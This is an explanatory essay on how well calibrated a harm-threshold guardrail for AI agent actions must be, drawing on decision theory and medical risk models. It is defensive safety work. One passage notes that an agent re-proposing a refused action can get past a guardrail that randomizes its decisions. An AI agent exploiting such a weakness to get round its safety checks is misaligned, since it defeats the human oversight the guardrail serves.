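# What calibration a guardrail needs when it refuses actions above a harm-probability threshold

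## How a harm threshold works and what calibration means

In AI safety, a guardrail is a component that checks each action an AI system proposes, or each output it produces, and either allows or refuses it. Many guardrails estimate the probability p that an action will cause some specified harm, and refuse the action if p ≥ t, where t is a fixed threshold. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a command line or an email account, proposes to delete a folder on a company's server, and the harm is the loss of data that somebody still needs. If t is 0.05, the guardrail allows the deletion when p is 0.03 and refuses it when p is 0.08.

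Whether the guardrail refuses the right actions then depends on how well estimates like 0.03 and 0.08 are calibrated. Estimates are calibrated when actions cause the harm as often as estimated, so that 8% of the actions with an estimate of 0.08 would cause it. Guardrails in practice are not perfectly calibrated, and some of the errors affect the refusals a great deal while others have no effect on them.

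The best-known advocate of the rule is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Introducing LawZero*, the post that announced his non-profit research organisation, he proposed checking whether an agent's proposed action is likely to cause harm and rejecting it if so. The estimates would come from what he calls a Scientist AI, a system trained to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) states the rule with a threshold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), gives the newest formal statement, which compares the odds of harm from acting with the odds of harm from abstaining. Cruder filters of this kind are already in use. With Google's *Safety settings* for its Gemini models, a developer can block content whose probability of being unsafe is high, medium and above,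 or low and above, though these filters are off by default.

### Where the threshold comes from

A guardrail can go wrong in two ways. It can allow a harmful action, which is a missed harm, or it can refuse a harmless one, which is a needless refusal. Let a missed harm cost M and a needless refusal cost F. Now take a batch of actions of which a share r would cause harm if allowed. Allowing one of them costs rM on average, and refusing one costs (1 − r)F on average. Refusing is at least as good when

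rM ≥ (1 − r)F, that is, when r ≥ F / (F + M).

So the right threshold is t = F/(F + M), which depends only on the ratio of M to F. If a missed harm is 19 times as bad as a needless refusal, t is 1/20, or 0.05. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, use the same ratio for a medical treatment whose benefit to a sick patient is 19 times its harm to a healthy one.

This threshold comes from medicine. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked it out in 1975 for a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient without knowing whether the patient has the disease. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) restates the rule. The doctor should treat once the probability of disease reaches 1/(1 + ratio), where the ratio is the loss from under-acting divided by the loss from over-acting. This is equivalent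 to F/(F + M).

The medical version defines M and F more carefully, as differences in cost. M is the cost of allowing a harmful action minus the cost of refusing it, and F is the cost of refusing a harmless action minus the cost of allowing it. In a colorectal cancer example that Rothblum and Yona cite, missing the cancer costs 100 and treating it still costs 11, so M is 89; treating a healthy patient costs 1, so F is 1 and the threshold is one in ninety. A guardrail's refusal can also have a cost even when it is correct, for instance if it stops an agent halfway through moving a database. F depends on what happens after the refusal. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, points out that one can either give an abstention a fixed penalty or score it by the result of whatever decision follows, such as a human's. F is small and the threshold should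 be low if a reviewer approves the harmless action a minute later, but F is larger if the task is abandoned.

Sending doubtful cases to a reviewer also has a medical precedent. Pauker and Kassirer's follow-up, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of ordering a test, which replaced the single threshold with two. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one, and tests in between. A guardrail that can allow, refuse or escalate would likewise have two thresholds, and its estimates would have to be reliable near both.

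All of this assumes that someone can put a number on how bad each mistake is. Nixon and colleagues regard that as the main limitation of the original method, so they start from the probability and use the formula to work out how much worse one mistake must be than the other to justify acting. A patient with a 6% chance of developing symptoms should receive antibiotics only if under-treating is at least about 16 times as bad as over-treating, and a doctor may be able to judge that without putting a number on either mistake. Similarly, whoever sets a guardrail's threshold t at 0.5 is treating a missed harm as exactly as bad as a needless refusal, whether or not they thought of it that way.

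It also shows a weakness of using one threshold for harms of different sizes. Google warns developers that its filters act on the probability of harm, not its severity. "The robot punched me" may have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although a developer might consider the second worse. A worse harm has a larger M, so it should have a lower threshold. A single t is right only for harms of roughly equal severity, so the harm has to be specified.

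Another assumption is that the operator wants to minimize the average loss, which is open to dispute when the harm is catastrophic. Simeone also considers a decision maker who judges an action by the result they can count on with probability 1 − α, for some small α, rather than by the average. If the only outcomes are harm and no harm, and the harm is worse than the refusal, this decision maker also uses a threshold, but it equals the tolerated risk α and doesn't depend on the exact losses. The reasons for choosing t are therefore open to argument, but the requirement that the estimates put actions on the correct side of t stays much the same.

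### Calibration and two ways to measure its absence

The derivation above compared t with r, the share of actions that would actually cause harm. A guardrail has only its own estimate, p, and calibration allows it to use p in place of r.

Let r(p), the actual harm rate at estimate p, be the share of actions given that estimate that would cause harm if allowed. The guardrail is calibrated if r(p) = p for every estimate it gives. Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017) proved in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* that if a calibrated estimate is the only information available, no decision rule has a lower expected loss than refusing when p ≥ F/(F + M).

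Calibration is a property of groups of actions, so it does not guarantee that the estimate for a particular deletion is correct. Nobody could check that estimate, because each action happens once and either causes harm or does not. Gao and colleagues proved that if there are so many possible cases that a test set will hardly ever contain the same one twice, no procedure can reliably use that test set to tell estimates that equal the true individual probabilities from estimates that are far off. They also ran a simulation with computer-generated documents, where the true probability that a document belongs to a topic is known. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, was almost perfectly calibrated even though its estimates for individual documents were badly wrong.

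Two calibrated forecasters can give different probabilities for the same event. Gopalan and Hu (2025) note in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that one may give a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and another 30%. Both can be calibrated because each number is an average over a different collection of days.

Real guardrails are off by some amount, and there are two standard ways to say by how much. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between harm rate and estimate, weighted by how often the guardrail gives each estimate:

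ECE = sum over all p of (share of actions with estimate p) × |r(p) − p|.

The maximum calibration error is the largest single gap |r(p) − p| at any estimate the guardrail gives.

Suppose a guardrail evaluates 1,000 proposed actions. It gives 800 of them an estimate of 0.01, and 16 of those are harmful, so the harm rate is 0.02 and the gap is 0.01. It gives 150 an estimate of 0.10, and 15 are harmful, so there is no gap. It gives the last 50 an estimate of 0.40, and 30 are harmful, so the harm rate is 0.60 and the gap is 0.20. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.018. The maximum calibration error is 0.20, more than ten times as large. As Rothblum and Yona observe, a bound on the maximum error is the stronger requirement, since an average of gaps cannot exceed the largest gap. A guardrail can have a low ECE and still give very bad estimates for a small class of actions.

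### What perfect calibration guarantees

From here on, the example is an agent that proposes 10,000 actions, which the guardrail sorts into four groups by their estimated probability of harm. A missed harm is 19 times as bad as a needless refusal, so t is 0.05, and losses are measured in needless refusals. For now, the guardrail is perfectly calibrated, so each group contains as many harmful actions as the estimates imply.

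| Group | Actions | Estimate p | Harmful if allowed | Cost of allowing all | Cost of refusing all | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 0.001 | 9 | 171 | 8,991 | allow |
| B | 600 | 0.04 | 24 | 456 | 576 | allow |
| C | 300 | 0.06 | 18 | 342 | 282 | refuse |
| D | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 1,140 | 40 | refuse |

The guardrail allows groups A and B and misses 33 harms, for a loss of 627. It refuses groups C and D, and 322 of those refusals are needless, which brings the total loss to 949.

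In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) summarize the benefits of calibration for a decision maker as "no surprises" and "no regrets". No surprises means that the expected loss equals the loss one would forecast by taking the estimates at face value. An operator could work out the figure of 949 before any action ran, using only the number of actions in each group and the guardrail's estimates.

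No regrets means that no post-processing would do better, where post-processing is any fixed rule that turns the guardrail's estimates into new ones before the threshold applies. The example can be checked row by row. Refusing group B as well would prevent 24 harms, which lowers the total by 456, but it would add 576 needless refusals, so the total would rise to 1,069. Allowing group C would avoid 282 needless refusals but add 342 in harm, for a total of 1,009. Stranger rules, such as refusing B while allowing C, are even worse. The guarantee covers only rules that work from the estimate. Someone who could identify the 24 harmful actions in group B would do better.

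Conversely, if the estimates are miscalibrated anywhere, some post-processing would improve decisions under some weighting of the two kinds of error. This result goes back to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in 1998, and Gopalan and colleagues build on it. That weighting may not be the one a given operator uses, so a correction that would help an operator whose ratio is 2 to 1 may not help one whose ratio is 19 to 1.

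### A calibrated guardrail can still be useless

Neither guarantee requires the guardrail's estimate to depend on the action it is evaluating. In the example, 111 of the 10,000 actions are harmful, a base rate of 0.0111. A guardrail that ignored its input and returned 0.0111 every time would be perfectly calibrated, because exactly 1.11% of the actions given that estimate are harmful. Simeone uses a constant forecast of this sort to show that calibration does not imply usefulness, as do Gopalan and Hu.

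Since 0.0111 is below 0.05, the constant guardrail refuses nothing. It misses all 111 harms, for a loss of 2,109, compared with 949 for the guardrail with four groups. Yet it keeps both guarantees. There is no surprise, because the forecast loss is 10,000 × 0.0111 × 19, which is also 2,109. There is also no regret, because someone who sees the same number every time could only refuse everything instead, for a loss of 9,889.

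The constant guardrail lacks discrimination, the ability to give harmful actions higher estimates than harmless ones. A guardrail can also have discrimination without calibration. Dividing every estimate in the table by ten keeps the groups in the same order, but only group D, at 0.06, still reaches the threshold, and the loss is 1,009. These estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, yet they produce far better decisions than the perfectly calibrated constant. Multiplying them by ten brings the loss back to 949, whereas no post-processing can recover distinctions that the constant guardrail never made. A calibrated guardrail's loss in this example can be anywhere from zero, if it picks out exactly the 111 harmful actions, to 2,109.

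Perfect calibration is thus easy to achieve if the estimates may be uninformative, but not if they must also distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. Rothblum and Yona attribute the remaining error to models fitting new cases less well than the ones they learned from and to changes in the cases themselves, while Gopalan and colleagues cite limits of computation and information. Yet correcting the estimates of the guardrail in the small illustration, which has a maximum calibration error of 0.20, would not have prevented any wrong decisions at a threshold of 0.05, because 0.01 and 0.02 are both below the threshold and 0.40 and 0.60 are both above it. Perfect calibration ensures that the refusals are as good as the estimates allow, but a weaker property is enough.

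## How estimation errors become missed harms or needless refusals

Consider all the actions that receive the same estimate p. The guardrail makes one decision for all of them, and what that decision costs depends on their actual harm rate, r(p). With M the cost of a missed harm, F the cost of a needless refusal and t = F/(F + M), allowing an action costs more than refusing it by an average of

r(p)M − (1 − r(p))F = (F + M)(r(p) − t).

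The better decision therefore depends on which side of t the actual rate is, but the guardrail can only compare p with t. When p and r(p) are on the same side of t, both comparisons lead to the same decision and the error in p costs nothing. When they are on opposite sides, the guardrail makes the worse decision for every action in the group, and the regret per action is

(F + M) × |r(p) − t|.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves this formula. It also proves that no rule using only the estimate does better than comparing r(p) with t, so the regret is the entire loss from miscalibration. The formula doesn't include the estimate p itself, which only determines whether there is any regret. A group with an actual harm rate of 0.08 therefore has the same regret per action whether the guardrail estimated 0.04 or 0.0001.

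When the guardrail underestimates harm, so that p is below the threshold t but r(p) is at or above it, it allows actions it should have refused and misses harms. An overestimate that crosses the threshold leads to needless refusals of actions it should have allowed. If one group's estimate is too low and another's is too high, the average estimate may be exactly right even though both decisions are wrong.

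The regret can never exceed the calibration error, apart from the factor F + M. If p and r(p) are on opposite sides of t, then t lies between them, so the distance from r(p) to t is at most the distance from r(p) to p. Averaging over all actions gives

regret per action ≤ (F + M) × ECE.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, prove this for every threshold, with costs scaled so that F + M = 1. They also give an example in which almost all of the calibration error turns into regret. Applied to a guardrail, the example has t = 0.75 and three quarters of the actions harmful. The harmful actions all get an estimate just under 0.75 and the harmless ones an estimate just over it, so the guardrail allows every harmful action and refuses every harmless one. The regret is 0.375 per action, and the ECE is only slightly higher.

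### Three errors in the running example

In the running example, a missed harm is as bad as 19 needless refusals and t is 0.05, so a wrong decision is as bad as 20 × |r(p) − 0.05| needless refusals per action. In the table below, the guardrail's estimates stay fixed while the actual harm rate changes for one group at a time.

| Group with the error | Estimate | Actual harm rate | Harms forecast | Actual harms | ECE | Regret |
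|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (9,000 actions) | 0.001 | 0.02 | 9 | 180 | 0.0171 | 0 |
| B (600 actions) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 24 | 48 | 0.0024 | 360 |
| C (300 actions) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 18 | 9 | 0.0009 | 120 |

The estimate for group A is too low by a factor of twenty, but allowing the group is still right, because its 180 harms are as bad as 3,420 needless refusals and refusing all 9,000 actions would cause 8,820. In group B, the guardrail allows 48 harms, which are as bad as 912 needless refusals, when refusing the whole group would have caused only 552. In group C, it refuses 291 harmless actions to prevent 9 harms, which are only as bad as 171 needless refusals.

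The error in A adds seven times as much to the ECE as the error in B and nineteen times as much as the error in C. An engineer trying to lower the ECE would therefore start with A, but correcting A would change no decisions. The maximum calibration error puts the three in the right order only by luck. If group D, estimated at 0.60, actually had a harm rate of 0.30, its gap would be far larger than any in the table, but refusing the group would still be better, with a loss of 70 against 570 for allowing it.

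The error in A still matters because it makes the operator's forecast wrong. From the estimates, the operator expected 33 missed harms and a total loss of 949, but the actual figures are 204 and 4,198. Calibration was supposed to give no surprises and no regrets, and this error removes only the first. An operator who would tolerate 50 missed harms in 10,000 actions, but not 200, would have decided to run the agent because the forecast total was too low, even though the guardrail then made the best decision about each group.

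The zero in the table is also correct only if the guardrail has no information beyond the estimate. Suppose 171 of the 180 harms in group A come from 300 actions, all deletions on one badly backed-up server. Refusing those 300 would prevent harm worth 3,249 but cause 129 needless refusals. Perez-Lebel and colleagues treat the loss from giving the same estimate to actions with different risks as a separate part of the total regret. Correcting the whole group's estimate from 0.001 to 0.02 would recover none of that loss.

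### Errors near the threshold and far from it

The farther an estimate is from t, the larger the error must be to cause a wrong decision. Group B's estimate of 0.04 leads to the wrong decision once the actual rate is a quarter higher. Group A's estimate would have to be too low by a factor of fifty, and group D's more than twelve times too high.

An estimation error does little damage, though, when the actual harm rate is only just on the other side of t from the estimate. If group B's actual harm rate were 0.051, allowing its actions would be a mistake, but the added loss would be only 0.02 per action, or 12 for all 600, because allowing and refusing are almost equally good at that rate. When an estimate is far from t, only a large error can put the actual rate on the other side, and if that rate is also far from t, the loss per action is large. For a group that the guardrail estimated at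 0.001 but whose actual harm rate was 0.60, the added loss would be 11 per action, compared with 0.6 for group B at an actual rate of 0.08.

With a low threshold, underestimating the probability of harm can lead to much more regret than overestimating it. If the threshold is 0.05, the actual harm rate can be at most 0.05 below it but as much as 0.95 above it. The regret from an overestimate is therefore at most one needless refusal per action, which occurs when the action was certain to be harmless. The regret from an underestimate can be as high as 19 needless refusals per action. The total regret would be 100 if none of the 100 actions in group D were harmful, and 1,900 if a group of 100 actions estimated at 0.001 were all harmful.

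### Thresholds of one in a thousand and below

A more serious harm calls for a lower threshold, and a given ECE guarantees less when the threshold is lower. Because F + M equals F/t, the bound on regret is ECE/t when regret is measured in needless refusals per action. An ECE of 0.01 therefore limits regret to 0.2 per action when t is 0.05. When t is 0.001, the limit is 10, which is unhelpful because an operator who refused everything would never have a regret above 1 per action. The bound is useful only when the ECE is smaller than the threshold.

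Suppose a missed harm is 999 times as bad as a needless refusal, so the threshold t is 0.001. A guardrail estimates a harm probability of 0.0001 for each of 10,000 actions, but their actual harm rate is 0.01. The guardrail allows all of them, including 100 harmful ones, for a loss of 99,900. Refusing every action would have reduced the loss to 9,900. The ECE is only 0.0099 because it measures the absolute difference between the estimate and the harm rate, even though the estimate is a tenth of the threshold and the harm rate is ten times the threshold.

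Researchers who estimate the probability of rare outputs from language models have run into the same problem. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, wanted to score estimates of how often a model produces a particular token, a word or piece of a word. Squared error would have been dominated by the most probable tokens. They used a loss based on the Itakura–Saito divergence instead, which in the notation used here is

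r/p − ln(r/p) − 1.

This loss depends only on the ratio of the actual rate to the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so this loss also penalizes underestimates more. The guardrail in the last example, whose estimate is a hundred times too low, would score about 94, while its squared error is below 0.0001.

This loss becomes infinite when the estimate is exactly zero, which happens when a search finds no input that triggers the rare output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a version that stays finite and lets users adjust how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. The paper tests it on small language models of one, two and four layers, with probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. When the two penalties were roughly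 equal, the paper's own estimation method beat the strongest existing method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the existing method could do better because it tends to estimate too high. For a guardrail against severe harms, underestimates are also much worse than overestimates, so an estimator that errs upwards may suit it better than one with less bias.

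Measuring errors as ratios fixes the problem of scale, but ratios, like the ECE, don't account for the threshold. Estimating an actual rate of one in a hundred million as one in a billion gets the same score as estimating an actual rate of 0.005 as 0.0005. If the threshold t is 0.001, only the second error changes a decision.

Some medical models operate at thresholds this low. *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk* (2026) evaluates thresholds from 0.1% to 0.5% for models that predict dangerously low blood sodium in older adults. The condition affected about 0.11% of the people studied, but the training data had one case for every four controls, so the models' estimates first had to be lowered to match the real prevalence. Without that correction, the estimated risk would average about 20%, and most people would be above a threshold of 0.5%.

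### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have studied threshold decisions since the 1970s, and many now score them with a measure called net benefit. For a guardrail, net benefit is the number of harms prevented minus t/(1 − t) times the number of needless refusals, all divided by the number of actions. The factor t/(1 − t) equals F/M, which is 1/19 in the running example. The calibrated guardrail in that example prevents 78 harms and makes 322 needless refusals, which subtract 322/19, or about 17. Its net benefit is therefore 61 per 10,000 actions, the same as preventing 61 harms with no needless refusals. Allowing everything scores zero, and refusing everything scores about −409. A plot of net benefit against the threshold is called a decision curve.

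Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, used net benefit to measure how miscalibration affects treatment decisions. They simulated sets of 500,000 patients in which 1%, 20% or 70% had the event, and a single predictor separated those patients from the rest anywhere from poorly to almost perfectly. Because the data were simulated, they could calculate each patient's true risk. They then distorted those risks in four ways, making them all too high, all too low, too extreme or too moderate, without changing how the patients ranked by risk.

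Miscalibration reduced net benefit throughout the simulations, with one exception. An error matters only if it moves an estimate across the threshold, but the simulated risks were continuous, so a general shift always moved some patients across. The exception arose when the estimates were too extreme, with low risks estimated too low and high risks too high. Between them was a point where the estimate was correct, which was 28% in one scenario with a 20% event rate. With the threshold also at 28%, no estimate crossed it, and Van Calster and Vickers found that the distorted model had the same net benefit as the perfectly calibrated one, although nearly all of its other estimates were wrong.

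They also found that a miscalibrated model can be worse than no model, meaning worse than treating everybody or treating nobody. Models that overestimated risk did worse than treating nobody at some thresholds above the event rate. Models that underestimated risk did worse than treating everybody at some thresholds below the event rate. Models whose risk estimates were too extreme could have both problems, while those whose estimates were too moderate never had either. Miscalibration did less damage when the model separated cases from non-cases well.

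Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, explains this pattern algebraically. A model beats treating nobody exactly when the event rate among the patients it selects is above the threshold t, and it beats treating everybody exactly when the rate among those it leaves out is below t. Overestimation adds low-risk patients to the selected group until treating that group is no longer worthwhile, and underestimation leaves too many high-risk patients untreated. His examples include two models fitted to data on seriously ill hospital patients. The simpler one, which used only age and blood pressure, did worse than treating everybody at thresholds between roughly 10% and 23%.

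In the running example, the base rate of harm is 0.0111 and the guardrail's threshold is 0.05. Because the threshold is above the base rate, overestimating harm could make the guardrail worse than none. If it estimated group A's probability of harm at 0.06 when the actual rate was 0.001, it would refuse 9,400 of the 10,000 actions and lose 9,769, compared with 2,109 for having no guardrail. Underestimation alone could not make it worse than none, because at worst the guardrail would allow everything and also lose 2,109. If the threshold t were 0.001, below the base rate, an operator without a guardrail would do best to refuse everything, and underestimation, not overestimation, could make the guardrail worse than that.

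Beating both defaults is a weak test, however. If group B's actual rate is 0.08, the harm rate is still only 0.6% among all allowed actions, far below the threshold, and 19.5% among refused ones. The guardrail passes both comparisons while losing 360 on group B.

The same failures occur with real patients. Van Calster and Vickers used data from 150 Norwegian men who had received chemotherapy for testicular cancer to develop a model that predicted whether the remaining lymph nodes contained only benign tissue, which would make surgery pointless. When they applied it to 315 patients in Indiana, where benign tissue was about half as common, the predicted risks were too extreme. At thresholds up to 15%, the model did worse than assuming that every patient had benign tissue, and between 65% and 90% it did worse than assuming that none did. After they recalibrated it on the Indiana data, it no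 longer did worse than either assumption, but this test favored the recalibrated model because it used the same data.

*Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom* (Collins and Altman, 2012) compared two scores for this risk in a much larger study, using the records of about two million patients from 364 general practices. The scores were a version of the Framingham score, adapted by the body that issues treatment guidance for the English health service, and QRISK2, a newer score developed on British data. Doctors were to consider patients high risk if their predicted risk was 20% or more. The Framingham score overestimated men's risk by about 5 percentage points at nearly every age, and at the 20% threshold it had no net benefit for men or women. QRISK2 was well calibrated except among the patients at highest risk. For men, its advantage was equivalent to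 finding five more cases per 1,000 with no additional unnecessary treatment.

Collins and Altman report that among 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, the Framingham score put 206 above the 20% threshold, 27 of whom had a recorded event, while QRISK2 put 110 above it, 18 of whom did. Few patients were followed for the full ten years, so these event counts are too low to compare directly with the threshold. With its threshold lowered to 15%, QRISK2 selected 191 men, 27 of whom had an event. Most of the difference in the number of men selected therefore came from the 5-point overestimate. The remaining 15 men per 1,000 reflect the Framingham score's slightly poorer ability to tell who was at risk. A weakness of the study is that nearly four in five patients had no recorded cholesterol ratio, which is an input to both scores, and the researchers filled in missing values statistically.

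Newer cardiovascular risk scores can still be miscalibrated, partly because of what counts as an event. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* (2026) tested three current scores, each against its own definition of cardiovascular disease and the definitions used by the other two. Most combinations of score and definition overestimated men's risk, but SCORE2 slightly overestimated it under two definitions and underestimated it under the third. Similarly, a guardrail's estimates of the risk of data loss could be too high if "data loss" means only files that nobody can ever recover, but the same estimates could be too low if it also includes files that take a day to restore from a backup.

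## Calibration requirements when the threshold is known

Once the operator has fixed a single threshold t, refusals don't require full calibration, because an error changes a decision only if p and r(p) are on opposite sides of t. One weaker requirement is that the estimates be accurate near t, where small errors can change a decision. Another, decision calibration, is that the forecast number of harms match the actual number, both among all allowed actions and among all refused actions. Each requirement rules out most of the errors the other allows, but neither is enough alone.

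### Accurate estimates near the threshold

Suppose an operator has established that r(p) = p for every estimate between 0.03 and 0.07, but knows nothing about the other estimates. In the running example, this range covers groups B and C. Group A, the 9,000 actions estimated at 0.001, could still have an actual harm rate of 0.5. The guardrail would then allow 4,500 harmful actions, for a regret equivalent to 81,000 needless refusals. Refusing all 10,000 actions would cause at most 10,000 needless refusals. Accuracy near the threshold doesn't prevent this error, because group A's estimate is far outside the range the operator checked.

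What is missing is a limit on the errors elsewhere, and that limit can be coarse. Let e be the largest error at any estimate, so that |r(p) − p| ≤ e. If p is below t − e, then r(p) is below t and allowing the action is right. If p is at least t + e, then r(p) is at least t and refusing it is right. Only estimates within e of the threshold can lead to a wrong decision, and even there the actual rate can be at most e − |p − t| beyond it. For those estimates,

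regret per action ≤ (F + M) × (e − |p − t|).

If e is 0.02 in the running example, only B and C are close enough to the threshold to matter. At worst, B's actual rate is 0.06 and C's is 0.04, which gives a regret of 120 + 60 = 180. The general bound of (F + M) × ECE would allow a regret of 4,000 for errors of the same size. If B and C are also calibrated, the regret is zero.

A lower threshold t requires a smaller error limit e. If t is 0.05, an e of 0.05 or more cannot ensure that any allowed action's true harm probability is below t, because no estimate is below t − e. If t is 0.001, no allowed action's harm probability may be underestimated by more than 0.001. A single limit for all estimates is stricter than necessary, because only errors in one direction matter for each estimate. For example, an estimate of 0.60 may be too low by any amount without changing the decision.

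### When no other cut-off would do better

Some guardrails give thousands of distinct estimates, each to only a few actions, so nobody could check that every estimate is on the right side of t. A weaker requirement is that the operator could not do better by moving the cut-off. Moving the cut-off means refusing actions when p ≥ s, for some number s other than t, while the estimates, F and M stay the same, so that t = F/(F + M) doesn't change.

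If s is below t, the guardrail now also refuses the actions with estimates from s up to t. Each of those refusals saves (F + M)(r(p) − t) on average, so the change lowers the total loss exactly when the average harm rate among those actions is above t. If s is above t, the guardrail now allows the actions with estimates from t up to s, which lowers the loss exactly when their average harm rate is below t. It follows that no other cut-off does better if and only if

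- the average harm rate over every interval of estimates that starts at t is at least t, and
- the average harm rate over every interval of estimates that ends just below t is at most t.

This argument uses an identity from Rossellini and colleagues: the difference in loss between any two rules equals a sum over the actions the rules treat differently.

The running example requires checking four averages: B alone, B with A, C alone, and C with D. Each group next to the threshold must be on the correct side by itself, while a group farther out only has to be on the correct side when averaged with all the groups between it and the threshold. The actual harm rate of group D, estimated at 0.60, could therefore be as low as 0.02, because C and D together would contain 20 harms in 400 actions, a rate of exactly 0.05. Refusing C while allowing D would save 60, but no single cut-off can do this because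 any cut-off high enough to allow D also allows C.

Researchers disagree about whether the comparison should include such rules. Rossellini and colleagues think including them sets an unrealistic standard, because nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) reply in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that excluding them is arbitrary and can hide some kinds of miscalibration, such as general overconfidence. An operator who discovered that only 2% of the actions estimated at 0.60 were harmful would correct that estimate to 0.02. The guardrail would then allow those actions while still refusing actions estimated at 0.06, though no operator would set up a guardrail that way from the start.

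### Estimates that are almost calibrated

Estimates that are very close to calibrated ones may not be enough. In 2023, Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues proposed a measure of this closeness, the distance from calibration. It is the smallest average change to the estimates that would make them perfectly calibrated. Unlike the ECE, it cannot jump when the estimates change by a tiny amount.

A guardrail with a fixed cut-off can decide badly even when its distance from calibration is small. In the example from Rossellini and colleagues, t is 0.75 and the guardrail gets every decision wrong, although all its estimates are within a tiny amount of 0.75. Three quarters of the actions are harmful, so moving every estimate to exactly 0.75 would make the guardrail perfectly calibrated. Its distance from calibration is therefore no more than that tiny amount. After the move, it would refuse every action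 and its loss would be 3/16 per action, half as much as before.

The same thing can happen at a low threshold. Suppose 500 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and the guardrail estimates 0.0499 for those and 0.0501 for the other 9,500. Every estimate is within 0.0001 of the calibrated value of 0.05. With t at 0.05, the guardrail allows all 500 harmful actions and refuses all 9,500 harmless ones, for a loss of 19,000. Refusing everything would have given a loss of 9,500.

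Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, use a similar example with rain forecasts of 49.99% and 50.01%. They attribute the problem to the fact that the distance from calibration changes gradually with the estimates, but a decision changes abruptly at the threshold. This is easiest to see with the smooth calibration error, which is always between half the distance from calibration and the full distance. To compute it, let y be 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, multiply each y − p by a weight w(p), and average over all actions. The smooth calibration error is the largest average that any weight function can produce, provided w changes no faster than p does. To expose the errors in the last example, w would have to be near 1 at 0.0499 and near −1 at 0.0501, but it may change by only 0.0002 between those estimates.

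These examples are extreme, since a guardrail that can barely tell two actions apart would not normally give all the harmful ones 0.0499 and all the harmless ones 0.0501. Hartline and colleagues cite an earlier result for the more ordinary case where the error r(p) − p changes no faster than p does. In that case, the ECE is at most of the order of the square root of the distance from calibration. An error of size b at one estimate is still at least b/2 at every estimate within b/2 of it, so large errors in opposite directions cannot be next to each other and cancel. This gives a guardrail with a fixed cut-off some protection, but it is weak, because a distance of 0.0001 limits the ECE only to the order of 0.01.

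### Randomizing the cut-off

Without that assumption, one can get a guarantee by making the chance of refusal change gradually with the estimate. Bairaktari and colleagues choose a step, say 0.01, and randomly round each estimate to the multiple of 0.01 just above or below it, with probabilities set so that the rounded value equals the original estimate on average. They then apply the threshold to the rounded value. With t at 0.05, an estimate of 0.047 becomes 0.05 with probability 0.7 and 0.04 with probability 0.3, so the guardrail refuses the action 70% of the time. The chance of refusal rises steadily from zero at an estimate of 0.04 to one at 0.05.

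In the example with 500 harmful actions at 0.0499, the guardrail now refuses each of them with probability 0.99. It misses about 5 harms instead of 500, and the loss falls from 19,000 to about 9,595, close to the 9,500 for a calibrated guardrail that estimates 0.05 for every action. Someone who knew that the order of the estimates was reversed could reduce the loss to zero. Randomizing only makes the guardrail about as good as a calibrated one with nearby estimates.

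A lemma in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) helps to explain how good the guarantee can be. If the step is σ, the chance of refusal rises from zero to one over a distance σ, which is a slope of 1/σ. The lemma shows that if the original estimates have a small error against all weight functions with slopes of about that size, the rounded estimates have a small error against any weights at all, at an extra cost of the order of σ for the rounding. A smooth calibration error of ε, which covers slopes up to 1, limits the error at slope 1/σ to ε/σ. The total is therefore of the order of

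ε/σ + σ,

which is smallest when σ is √ε. A wider step hides more of the errors but moves the estimates farther.

Hartline and colleagues reached the same rate by adding random noise to the estimates. Their proof uses differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding noise that makes the results for similar inputs hard to tell apart. Here the similar inputs are two nearby estimates. If losses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the distance from calibration is ε, and the noise has a typical size of √(2ε), their bounds add up to an extra loss of at most 6√(2ε) per action, compared with any calibrated guardrail within ε of the original. They also proved that no method using only the estimates can do better than order √ε.

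At low thresholds this guarantee is weak. If t is 0.05 and a missed harm counts as a loss of 1, a needless refusal counts as a loss of 1/19. A distance of 0.0001 then limits the extra loss to 0.085 per action, equivalent to about 1.6 needless refusals, and an operator who refused every action would do better than that. The bound is useful only when the distance is below about 0.00004, or about one in 70 million if t is 0.001. The constants in such proofs are pessimistic, but a bound based only on the distance cannot avoid the square root.

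Bairaktari and colleagues avoid the square root by measuring calibration on the rounded estimates. If their measure is at most α, no post-processing of the rounded estimates can lower the loss by more than 4α. The guarantee also holds for a version that always rounds down, which makes the decisions predictable again. Rounding down would not fix the guardrail in the example, since 0.0499 would become 0.04 and 0.0501 would become 0.05, but the measure would be large enough to alert the operator to the problem.

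Predictable decisions matter if an agent can propose the same action again. A guardrail that refuses an action half the time has a 0.875 probability of allowing it at least once in three attempts, unless it reuses its first decision.

### Decision calibration

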